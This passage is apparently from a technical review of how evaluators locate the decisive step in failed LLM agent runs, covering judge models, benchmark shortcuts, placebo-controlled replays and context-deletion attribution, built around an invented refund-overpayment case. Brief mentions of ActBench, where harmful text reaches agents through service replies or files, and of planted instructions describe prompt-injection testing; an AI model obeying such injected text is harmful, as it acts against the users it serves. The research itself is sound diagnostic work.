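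Zheng and colleagues then used a technique they call grafting to try to get the hidden information into the model's answer. They identified attention heads, components that control which earlier text the model draws on, that usually concentrated on the faulty step. The software counts each head's focus as a vote for a step and strengthens the winning step's number in the calculation that produces the answer. Step accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 14% to 30% on short logs. The technique needs labeled logs only for choosing the heads.

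GPT-5.6 Terra's plain answers scored higher than the best probe, so an evaluator with access to a strong commercial model has little reason so far to prefer a probe. Probes also examine the judge rather than the agent that failed, so a good score gives no direct evidence about the mechanism inside that agent.

### High scores without reading

A rule that ignores a log's content can sometimes beat every judge. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that always names the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse on all three.

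The rule succeeds because the label in most of these failures marks the moment when the agent gave up, which usually comes last. For 38 failures where replay could confirm a step that made success impossible, the best simple position rule scored 44%, barely above the 43% expected from random guessing in such short runs.

The judges were partly working from a different definition of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step in such cases is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Evaluators should therefore tell the judge whether to look for the origin of the error or the last chance to prevent it.

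To correct a published score, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best simple position rule:

L = Acc(judge) − Acc(best position rule)

The rules always name the first, middle or last step. To avoid choosing a rule that did well by luck, the researchers pick a rule using half the logs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and repeat this many times.

Some Who&When results still show large gains after the correction. RAFFLES, a judging system from 2025, scored 51.6% on the short logs, 35.7 points above the 15.9% for always naming the first step. CHIEF gains 17.2 points on the long logs, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 31 points. Six of ten published results clearly beat the position rules. Zhang and colleagues' own best result on long logs did not. Naagarajan and Streif count it as 8.6%, below the 12.1% for always naming the last step. The correction also depends on which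 rules it includes. If it includes "always name the second step", the best original score on short logs falls below the baseline too.

### Planted errors and the words that reveal them

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so *Who&When Pro* (2026) plants errors instead. Its software exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts a mistake at a chosen step, and keeps the result if the run then fails. This produces 12,326 failed runs, with text, images or video, in which the step containing the planted mistake is known.

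Judges do much better on runs with planted mistakes. DeFA found the decisive step in 80.3% of 300 text logs, and a judge that read the whole log at once found it in about 70%. But planting a mistake can leave clues that make it easy to find.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without using the task or comparing steps. In the two *Who&When Pro* text systems that record the agent's reasoning, the classifier used that reasoning to find the planted error in 100% and 95.2% of runs. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% when given whole logs from the first system.

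The words that the classifier weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now", which fit the planted reasoning. In one run, the agent decided that a book had been "accounted for" and went to put it on the sofa, although it had not found the book. A careful judge would notice this by checking the earlier steps, but the classifier could detect it from the style of the sentence alone. Xu and Gao can't tell how much of the classifier's success came from such cues in the wording and how much came from mistakes that a reader could recognize in a single step.

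### Four tests for a benchmark

Xu and Gao propose four tests for whether a score reflects careful reading. The word classifier is an example of input restriction, in which a predictor sees only part of the log. If such a predictor does well on a benchmark, a high score there can't show that a judge compared the steps.

Input restriction can't show whether a particular judge relies on the same cue, so another test moves the cue while leaving the error in place. In the first system, ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted mistake in 310 of 311 runs, because of how the software resumed the run. Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the remaining steps. They then measured how often a judge's answer moved with the cue:

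F = Pr[f(X′) = c(X′) | f(X) = c(X)]

Here X is the original log, X′ is the edited one, f is the judge's answer, and c is the step the cue points to. A judge that simply names the last step with reasoning would have an F of 1.

Four judges trained on ALFAgent's labels scored 99.7% to 100% on the original logs. After the edit, the two smaller judges fell to about 2% and 1%, and the two larger ones to 64% and 69%. The same edit lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, by at most 9 points. But F was below 0.09 for every trained judge, because their wrong answers picked various later steps instead of the new last one. Evaluators should therefore check the loss of accuracy as well as F.

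Residual accuracy, the third test, is the judge's accuracy on the logs that a simple predictor gets wrong. It has to be read together with the logs that only the simple predictor gets right. If G is the share of all logs that only the judge gets right, and L is the share that only the predictor gets right, then

Acc(judge) − Acc(predictor) = G − L

This example uses Xu and Gao's figures for 168 video logs. Always guessing the final step is right for 123 logs (73.2%) and wrong for 45. GPT-4.1 is right for 27 of those 45, so its residual accuracy is 60%, but it is wrong for 39 of the 123 that the guess gets right. In total it is right for 27 + 84 = 111 logs, or 66.1%, which is 7.1 percentage points lower than the guess. GPT-4.1 finds errors that the guess can't, but the guess is the better choice for these logs if only one of the two can be used.

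The remaining test, aggregation, checks whether a ranking depends on the mix of failures or on the scoring rule. On a benchmark called AFTraj, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier was 17.6 points better on planted errors and 34.5 points worse on natural ones. If planted errors make up a share w of the test, its lead is

17.6w − 34.5(1 − w)

which is zero when w is about 0.66. That happens to be the share in AFTraj. With more natural failures, GPT-4.1 would win. On Aegis, where the task is to name every faulty agent, blaming all of them scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But it named exactly the right set in only 1.5% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 did so in 20.7%.

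### From a reading to a list of tests

GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural errors in AFTraj and the word classifier found 20.0%, so reading the whole log adds something when nobody has planted the mistake. This is encouraging for evaluators, who mostly investigate natural failures. Still, an accuracy of about one half is too low to blame a step without further evidence.

Reading the trace can be enough to choose which steps to replay. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the labeled step was among the candidates given to the final judge in 83.2% of logs, but the judge picked it in only 52.7%. Replays could identify the labeled step in some of the logs where it was a candidate but the judge didn't pick it. The length of the candidate list matters, since a list of every step would always contain the right one but save no replays. Testing five steps of a 50-step run, with 20 continuations each,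 takes 100 continuations, compared with 1,000 for testing all 50.

A diagnosis made by reading the trace can also be useful even if the cause it identifies is unproven. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses of failed spreadsheet tasks into a system that writes guidance for future runs. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when the system used its own diagnoses. Accuracy on the new tasks measures whether the guidance works, even if DeFA identified the wrong step in some of the old ones.

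To explain a particular failure, an evaluator should ask the judge for several candidate steps and add a few the judge did not choose, including some early ones. For the refund run, the list might contain steps 3, 4 and 5 from the judge, and step 1 as a check. If replays show that an added step matters more than the judge's candidates, the evaluator needs a longer list.

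## Testing a suspected action by changing it

After reading the refund trace, the evaluator has four steps to test: steps 3, 4 and 5 as suspects, and step 1 as a check. The test for each of them goes like this:

1. Restore the run to the moment just before the step.
2. Execute a different action there.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue on its own to the end.
4. Repeat this k times and record how often the run ends well.
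5. Restore the same state again, execute the agent's original action, and let the agent continue k times. This is the placebo replay.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the change.

Canale and Soulis call this difference causal repair and write it as

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where a′ replaces the original action aₜ at step t, each sum runs over k continuations, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

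### What the placebo removes

A placebo replay restores the agent's state, restarts the agent, and lets it make new random choices at every later step, but leaves the suspected action unchanged. It is like the placebo group in a drug trial, which gets everything except the drug.

Suppose the evaluator makes the agent read the ticket slightly differently at step 1, then reruns the remaining steps many times, and 30% of the runs end in overpayment. If 30% also end in overpayment when the agent reads the ticket as before, the change had no effect on the chance of overpayment. Comparing the changed runs only with the original run, which did overpay, would wrongly suggest that the change lowered that chance by 70 percentage points.

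Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured how often this happens in real systems. They took 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of system and task set, and restored them at steps where a judge model had found a local error. In one set of continuations they kept the original step, and in the other they replaced it with a correction. These are the shares of failed runs that then succeeded, for five of the seven:

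| System and tasks | Original step kept | Step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat, exam questions (MMLU) | 1% | 42% |
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1% | 47% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28% | 51% |
| MathChat, school mathematics (GSMPlus) | 42% | 49% |
| Magentic-One, research tasks (GAIA) | 3% | 8% |

The repair rate on school mathematics was 49%, but 42% of runs recovered without a repair. The difference of 7 points has a 95% interval from −3 to +18, so the corrections may have had no effect. On the exam questions, almost none of the runs recovered by themselves, and the corrections clearly helped.

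Successful runs need a placebo too. When Huang and colleagues restored successful Magentic-One runs and kept the original step, only 37% succeeded again. Without a placebo, an evaluator who changed a step in these runs would probably conclude that the original action had been essential, whatever the action was.

### Choosing again or substituting the right action

The evaluator can change an action in two main ways. Resampling lets the same agent choose again, and substitution forces a particular action, usually one that somebody considers correct. For the refund run, the invented figures from earlier give these chances of overpayment:

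| Step | Original action kept | Agent chooses again | Right action substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reading the ticket | 0.30 | 0.30 | none needed |
| 3, opening a policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | about 0 |
| 4, writing its conclusion | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 5, issuing the refund | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |

The results of the two methods differ most at step 5. Resampling that step almost never helps, because an agent that has written "a full refund is due" pays 200 euros 98% of the time. Substituting a payment of 40 euros always works. Resampling is useful if the shop wants to add an automatic retry, because it shows what this agent would probably have done with another chance. If the shop wants to add a rule or a human check, it can use substitution to find out whether that particular fix would have worked.

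Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use an option in between. They let the agent choose again but reject its original action, so every replay tries something different. If r is the chance that the agent would repeat its original action, then

effect of choosing again = (1 − r) × effect of choosing anything else

At step 3, the agent opens the old policy half the time, so an effect of 0.60 shrinks to 0.30. At step 5, where r is 0.98, an effect of 1.00 shrinks to 0.02. Li and colleagues, who train coding agents with this method, skip steps where the agent is nearly certain, because the only alternatives are actions it would rarely take.

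A substituted action can also give the agent information it never had. If the evaluator replaces the conclusion at step 4 with "40 euros is due", the agent no longer needs to understand the policy. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the right answer to the model that writes their corrections and told it not to use the answer directly. When they withheld the answer, the repair rate on one set of difficult search questions fell by 21 percentage points. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one tool call as a replacement. Their software deletes the free-text reason for the action and shortens other text, so the model proposing the repair can't pass the agent a plan.

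### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, open-source software released in June 2026, lets an evaluator change a step in five ways: have the agent choose again, force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. To find the decisive step, the software has the agent choose again at each step in turn and compares the results with the original run, not with a placebo.

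In this comparison, steps 1, 2 and 3 of the refund run all have the same effect, 0.70, because choosing again at an early step also means redoing all the later choices. Shah therefore looks for the last step with a measurable effect instead of the step with the largest effect. In the refund run, this point of commitment is step 4.

The rule finds the end of the period in which the agent could have recovered, but it can't separate step 3, which raised the chance of overpayment, from steps 1 and 2, which didn't. A placebo can separate them, because the effects measured against it are zero at steps 1 and 2 and 0.30 at step 3, the same as the losses from Shen and colleagues' method. These comparisons need no extra replays as long as the tools return the same results each time. Keeping the action at step 3 and letting the agent continue is then the same experiment as letting it choose again at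 step 4, so each set of continuations can be used twice.

Some failures need two bad steps together, and for these Shah estimates Shapley shares:

1. Put the steps of the run in a random order.
2. Leave every step free, run the agent K times, and record how often the outcome is bad.
3. Hold the first step in the order at its original action and run the agent K times again. The change in the rate of bad outcomes is that step's contribution.
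4. Hold the next step as well, and continue until every step is held.
5. Do the same with the order reversed, so that a step held late the first time is held early the second time.
6. Repeat with new random orders and average each step's contributions.

The same set of held steps often comes up in several orders. Shah runs new continuations each time, because reusing an old estimate would copy its random error into many contributions. The contributions would then look more consistent than they are, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. The method therefore needs many runs. One order of six steps needs seven sets of continuations, so with K = 20 an order and its reverse take 280 runs, and twenty such pairs take 5,600. The software stops when it reaches a set budget.

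Shah tested the software on two small artificial models with known causes. In one, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified it. The other was the joint failure described earlier, in which the two responsible steps got shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step got about 0. The estimators can therefore identify known causes in a simple case. Shah did not test them on failures of real language-model agents with known causes. Runs of those agents may have dozens of steps, and their outcomes may be hard to score.

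The refund run also shows a problem with the Shapley shares. With the invented figures, and assuming that the written conclusion has the same effect whichever policy is open, steps 3, 4 and 5 get 0.10, 0.29 and 0.31. The payment gets the largest share because holding it at 200 euros guarantees an overpayment, even when the agent has read the current policy and concluded that 40 euros is due. But the payment merely carries out a decision, and Shah warns against blaming such calls.

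### Thirteen models try to repair 62 failures

ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tests how well models diagnose failed agents. Its tasks are set in a simulated online shop, where an agent pays compensation for late deliveries, handles product recalls and corrects stock records. They contain traps such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one, two customers with the same name, or a delivery date that appears only in a handwritten note. An ordinary program checks the final state of the shop, including whether every refund is correct to the cent.

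The agents were small models. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that seemed systematic. They first required the agent to fail at least two of three attempts at the task. They then replayed the original action five times at the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and kept the run if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

Canale and Soulis then gave each failed run to thirteen models, told them that it had failed but not why, and asked each model for one step and one replacement action. They ran five continuations with the replacement and compared them with five placebo replays at the same step. The table shows seven of the models and a baseline that replays the original action at a random step. The table's last column ranks the models by how often they chose the step that most of the other models chose.

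| | Success after the change | Causal repair | Rank by repair | Rank by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.5% | +47.1 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 13 | 8 |
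| Random step, no change | 27.7% | −0.6 | | |

More than a quarter of the continuations in the random-step baseline succeeded even though nobody had changed anything. This is surprising because the average success rate in the selection test was only 3.5%. Many random steps probably came before the first irreversible action, so the agent could redo more of its research. Taking the placebo into account also changes the ranking of some models. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher success rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but more of its successes would have happened without any change.

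The ranking is weak evidence about which model is best. Grok 4.7's score has a 95% interval from +40 to +63, and none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4 when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer, which would have put it fourth. All four Claude models in the main test ran below their highest reasoning setting.

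Scoring the models by agreement would have moved GPT-6 Astra from eighth place to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash from fourth to eleventh. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. One reason may be that a run can have several good places for a repair. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 can work. A benchmark with one labeled step would reject one of these answers, while ReplayRCA accepts both. A high causal repair score therefore doesn't show that a model found where the failure began.

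Position alone was also a poor guide to the best place for a repair. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. For five of the failures, no model's repair worked in any continuation. One action can't fix several independent mistakes, and in the 13 runs where the checker found at least three kinds of error, repairs gained only 13.4 points on average.

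### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening live

Five models also supervised runs as they happened. These included the same 62 failures and 25 runs that would normally succeed. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could replace only one action per run. It had no access to the run's outcome.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. On the 62 failing runs, its live interventions raised the success rate by 30.6 points, 14.5 fewer than its repairs after the fact (95% interval 5 to 23). The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference. In 81% of its live interventions, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early. After these interventions, the agent still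 had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

A shop choosing a supervisor for its refund agent should therefore test the candidates on live runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with open weights, scored +27.5 in the live test after a 5-point deduction for each intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +18.1, and the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored +29.1.

### One failure with five replays per test

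Canale and Soulis publish the details of one failure. The agent had to compensate a customer named Louis Michel for late deliveries. It issued refunds at steps 39 to 42, sent an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checker flagged only a missing or incomplete email.

The thirteen models proposed changes at three steps. The table shows one change at each step, with 95% intervals (calculated by Newcombe's method) that were not in the original paper. The last column uses Fisher's exact test to give the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the change had no effect.

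| Change | Success after the change | Success after the placebo | Difference in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 (+19 to +96) | 0.048 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 (+3 to +88) | 0.17 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 (−88 to −3) | 0.17 |

The new email probably helped, but its true effect could be from modest to almost total. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 57%. The evidence for looking up an order at step 34 is weaker. The interval for its effect barely excludes zero, and the exact test, which is more reliable with so few replays, gives a 17% probability that chance alone would produce such a difference. The data also can't show whether step 43 or step 34 was the better place to intervene.

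The statistics for step 42 are just as weak, but there is other evidence. The checker had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so €2.66 was presumably the right amount. Changing it to €12.26 would make the run fail, whatever the agent did next. Knowing how the task works can therefore make up for a small number of replays.

Nine of the thirteen models proposed a new email at step 43, and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded. However, all nine comparisons seem to rely on the same five placebo replays, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks. If we treat the nine emails as one repair, the interval for the effect runs from +32 to +92 points. It is still wide because the placebo's success rate is uncertain, so ten more placebo replays would have been more useful than another model's email.

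The placebo at step 42 keeps the refund and lets the agent write a new email at the next step, so it also shows how often a new email leads to success. The run succeeded in one of five continuations with the original email, three of five when the agent wrote a new one, and five of five with the best replacements. These results fit the idea that the agent could often write a good email but happened to write a bad one, although fifteen replays are too few to establish it.

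### How many replays the refund needs

Before testing single steps, the evaluator should rerun the whole task several times. If the agent nearly always fails, there may be no decisive later step. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from the start with the chance from later points in the run. Among 25 natural failures, 13 had a later stretch from which failure was more likely, 5 were failing from the start, and 7 gave unstable results.

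For a single step, let p be the chance of overpayment after the change and q the chance after the placebo. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

continuations with the change and the same number with the placebo. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection. If the difference is half as large, n is roughly four times as large. The formula gives slightly too few when n is small, so the table shows what Fisher's exact test would need for the refund run:

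| Step | Agent chooses again | Right action substituted |
|---|---|---|
| 3, opening a policy | about 50 | 10 |
| 4, writing its conclusion | 18 | 4 |
| 5, issuing the refund | about 400 | 4 |

With five continuations on each side, the evaluator could confirm that substituting the right conclusion or payment works, but would probably miss the effect of choosing again at step 3. Testing whether the old policy mattered takes far fewer continuations if the evaluator substitutes the current policy than if they wait for the agent to open it by itself.

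Showing that step 1 doesn't matter takes more work than showing that step 3 does. The evaluator needs about 160 continuations on each side to narrow the 95% interval to ±10 points. With only ten on each side, the interval would be about ±40 points, so finding no significant effect would be weak evidence that step 1 doesn't matter.

Nobody knows p and q in advance, so a small pilot of perhaps ten continuations on each side can help to choose n. The evaluator should then fix n and run a new set, because adding replays until the result becomes significant makes a false positive much more likely. Testing many steps also raises the risk of a false positive. If five irrelevant steps are each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one seems to matter can reach 23%. Testing each step at the 1% level keeps that chance to at most 5% but needs about 50% more replays.

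When replays take a lot of compute, it makes sense to replay some steps more than others. Meng and colleagues, who use replays to train search agents, check a decision more often when they expect a larger error in their estimate of its value and less often when the replay takes more compute. Their chance of checking a decision grows with the square root of expected squared error divided by the replay's compute, after weighting for how much the decision matters in training. An evaluator could do the same on a smaller scale by running more continuations from uncertain steps. Replaying from a late step usually takes less compute, because less of the run remains.

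### Four other methods

Several other methods test steps by changing them, but most lack a placebo. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to label the decisive step in failed runs, then trains a small model on the labels. To produce the labels, another model, which is given the correct solution, proposes a corrected action for each step, starting from the first. The software runs one continuation per correction and stops at the first success.

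A harmless rewording can pass this test by chance, as it can with CausalFlow's score. In the refund run, the search would stop at step 1 or step 2 about 91% of the time, although neither was a mistake. AgenTracer's real error rate could be far lower, since some systems almost never recover by themselves, but we can't tell without a placebo.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edit the plan or the instructions that a coordinating agent sends to the others. They run each edit three times and count the diagnosis as validated if at least two continuations succeed. Their edits turned 17.6% of continuations into successes on two sets of harder tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on GSMPlus. For GSMPlus they used MathChat. Huang and colleagues later measured a 42% recovery rate with no edit on the same system and task set. The underlying models differed, so the figures are not directly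 comparable. But if 42% of continuations succeed without an edit, a useless edit has a 38% chance of at least two successes in three, which would count as validating the diagnosis.

DoVer does include a different and useful check, in which a model examines whether the agents followed the edited instruction. If they didn't, a failed repair doesn't count against the diagnosis. In one case, the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Depending on the task set, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive.

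CausalFlow, the method from Bonagiri and colleagues that tries up to three corrections per step, repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). It has no placebo either. For the search and medical browsing tasks, a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed, instead of the agent continuing the run. When Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of these sets by hand, about 9% of the search repairs and 14% of the medical browsing repairs were wrong. A prediction takes much less computation than a replay, but it is a judge's opinion of what the agent would do and has the same weaknesses as reading the trace.

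*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair message to the recorded conversation at the suspected step, reruns the agent, and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* has two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. But the repaired runs used temperature 0 and the controls used 0.2, so the message wasn't the only difference between them.

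| Method | What changes | Continuations per change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | one action, corrected with knowledge of the solution | 1 | none |
| DoVer | a coordinator's plan or instruction | 3 | none, but checks that agents followed the edit |
| CausalFlow | one step, with up to three corrections | 1, sometimes predicted | none |
| REFLECT | an added repair message | 1 or more | placebo and wrong-step repair |
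| ReplayRCA | one tool call | 5 | original action at the same step |

The refund test would benefit from the wrong-step control. Suppose the evaluator inserts a message at step 3 telling the agent to check the policy's date, and this prevents the overpayment. If the same message works just as well at step 1, the agent needed the reminder at some point before it opened the policy, and the result doesn't single out step 3.

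## Testing what the agent had read

Suppose the shop's agent saved the note "damaged goods get full refunds" to its memory while handling another customer, and now reads it at the start of every run. Even with the current policy open, it refunds 200 euros instead of 40 in 90% of runs. Letting it choose again at any step hardly helps, because it still has the note in its context. Forcing a payment of 40 euros would correct the refund but wouldn't explain why the agent keeps getting the amount wrong. To find out, the evaluator has to change what the agent reads. The same applies when the cause is a line in the instructions, a retrieved document or an earlier mistake in the conversation.

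Counting which texts appear before failures is not enough to show which ones caused them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried this with recorded runs from ActBench, a safety test in which harmful text reaches agents through replies from outside services or through local material such as files. Service replies carried the harmful text in 84.9% of the runs where the attack worked, but also in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure may reflect only how ActBench's designers built the test.

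### Four ways to edit the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring a state, with a replay certificate to show that the restoration works, and changing only the history that the agent sees. The same agent then continues. They name four kinds of edit:

| Edit | In the refund run | What a changed outcome would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the error | The note now promises a partial refund | The mistake in the note mattered |
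| Attribute the same words to another source | The sentence arrives as a message from the customer | The source of the words mattered |
| Substitute neutral text of equal length | A note about parcel sizes takes its place | The content mattered, not just the amount of text |
| Insert a controlled error | The note appears in a run that never had it | The note can cause overpayment in a sound run |

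One experiment covers both repair and insertion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

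Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the drop. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. An evaluator can't assume that an old error in the history influenced the agent, even if similar errors influence other models.

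*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a source by taking a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and presenting the same words as a user's message, a tool result or a memory entry. Every version included a request to check the work. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the wrong arithmetic when it appeared only in its own reasoning. It flagged 87% of the claims when they also appeared as memory entries, but only 3% when they also appeared as tool results. Across twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each, the most effective source label raised the flagging rate significantly in ten, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

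But the comparison changes more than the source, because the outside versions include the claim twice and the baseline includes it once. In a test on one model, Chen and colleagues found that part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, even without a role label. They counted only explicit corrections, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Relabeling therefore led the models to point out errors but didn't improve their final answers. In the refund case, the evaluator should measure how much the agent pays, since an agent could criticize the note and still follow it.

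The precedent for substituting text of equal length comes from agents playing a repeated game in which they can cooperate or act selfishly. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *The Memory Curse* (2026) replaced 78 of 80 remembered rounds with invented cooperative ones. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, with smaller gains for weaker models. A long history alone therefore didn't prevent cooperation. But the new rounds were examples of good behavior rather than neutral text, so the gains could have come from removing bad memories, adding good ones, or both.

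Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. It would compare a short history with a long harmless one, a repaired history with the original, and the same words attributed to two different sources. If length is the problem, the developer should shorten the history. If the errors matter, the developer should correct them, and if the source matters, the harness should label text differently.

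### When the damage is also in the environment

Suppose the agent made a mistake earlier in the run and marked the lamp as "destroyed" in the order system, when it was only damaged. The mistake is now in two places, the conversation history and the order system. These invented figures give the chance of overpayment for each combination:

| | Order system has "destroyed" | Order system has "damaged" |
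|---|---|---|
| History contains the mistake | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| History repaired | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Repairing only the history lowers the chance by 0.20. The agent no longer sees its own mistake in the conversation, but it still finds "destroyed" when it looks up the order. Repairing both lowers the chance by 0.85, which is the total effect of the mistake. An evaluator who edited only the history would conclude that the mistake hardly mattered.

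Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the smaller figure a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing what the agent is shown while the environment stays the same. This effect can depend on the state of the environment. If the order system already had the right entry, repairing the history would lower the chance by 0.45 instead of 0.20.

The mixed version can also create a situation that would never arise in a normal run. The history now shows the agent entering "damaged", while the order system still has "destroyed". The agent might stop to investigate the contradiction, and the result would reflect the edit as well as the original mistake. To measure the mistake's total effect, the evaluator can correct both the history and the order system, or return to the moment before the mistake and substitute the right entry.

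An agent's environment can account for a large share of its failures. *ChainSWE* (2026), as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, has coding agents fix several bugs in the same software, one after another. Agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code before each one and applied correct fixes for the earlier bugs, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the code as they had left it. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

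### Removing passages to see which ones mattered

These edits need a suspect, but a long context may contain hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the influential ones by deleting many at once:

1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, with each passage having an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would still give its original response.
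4. Repeat with other random selections.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which passages remain.

The formula, called a linear surrogate, is

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the original response, d is the number of passages, and vᵢ is 1 if passage i stays and 0 if it goes. The weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The left side, called the logit, can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

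Suppose the evaluator wants to know why the agent wrote "a full refund is due" in the original refund run. Two passages are under suspicion, the old policy and an angry sentence in the ticket:

| Old policy | Angry sentence | Probability of the response | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| kept | deleted | 0.35 | −0.6 |
| deleted | kept | 0.07 | −2.6 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.027 | −3.6 |

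Deleting the policy lowers the logit by 3 whether or not the angry sentence is present, and deleting the angry sentence lowers it by 1 whether or not the policy is present, so their scores are 3 and 1. A linear model would fit the probabilities less well, because deleting the angry sentence lowers the probability by 0.25 when the policy is present but by only about 0.04 when it is absent.

The evaluator can test every combination when there are only two passages, but 98 passages have far too many combinations to test. Usually only a few passages matter, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fitting method that favors weights of zero. In one case, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In their tests with planted instructions, the method ranked the planted text as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

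The formula can fail when two passages contain the same information, like the old policy and the leftover promise of full refunds in the earlier example. Suppose the agent writes "a full refund is due" with probability 0.60 if it sees either passage or both, and 0.03 if it sees neither. An ordinary linear fit to all four combinations gives each passage a score of about 1.9, so it detects both, while deleting one at a time would miss them. But the fit predicts that deleting one would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.36, when it would actually stay at 0.60. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving some deletions out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their effects.

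If the evaluator asks what led to the 200-euro payment and keeps the sentence "a full refund is due" in the context, the old policy may score near zero, because the agent can read the conclusion and no longer needs the policy. The evaluator should therefore trace the payment to the conclusion first, and then the conclusion to the policy.

Deletions can also change the meaning of what remains. If the policy begins "These rules applied until March", deleting that sentence makes the old rules look current. The method also measures the probability of particular words, so a passage can score highly because deleting it changes how the agent phrases its conclusion, even if the refund stays the same. Scoring only the amount in the payment request avoids this problem. After finding a high-scoring passage, the evaluator should still remove or replace it and let the agent finish the run.

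### Asking about one part of an action

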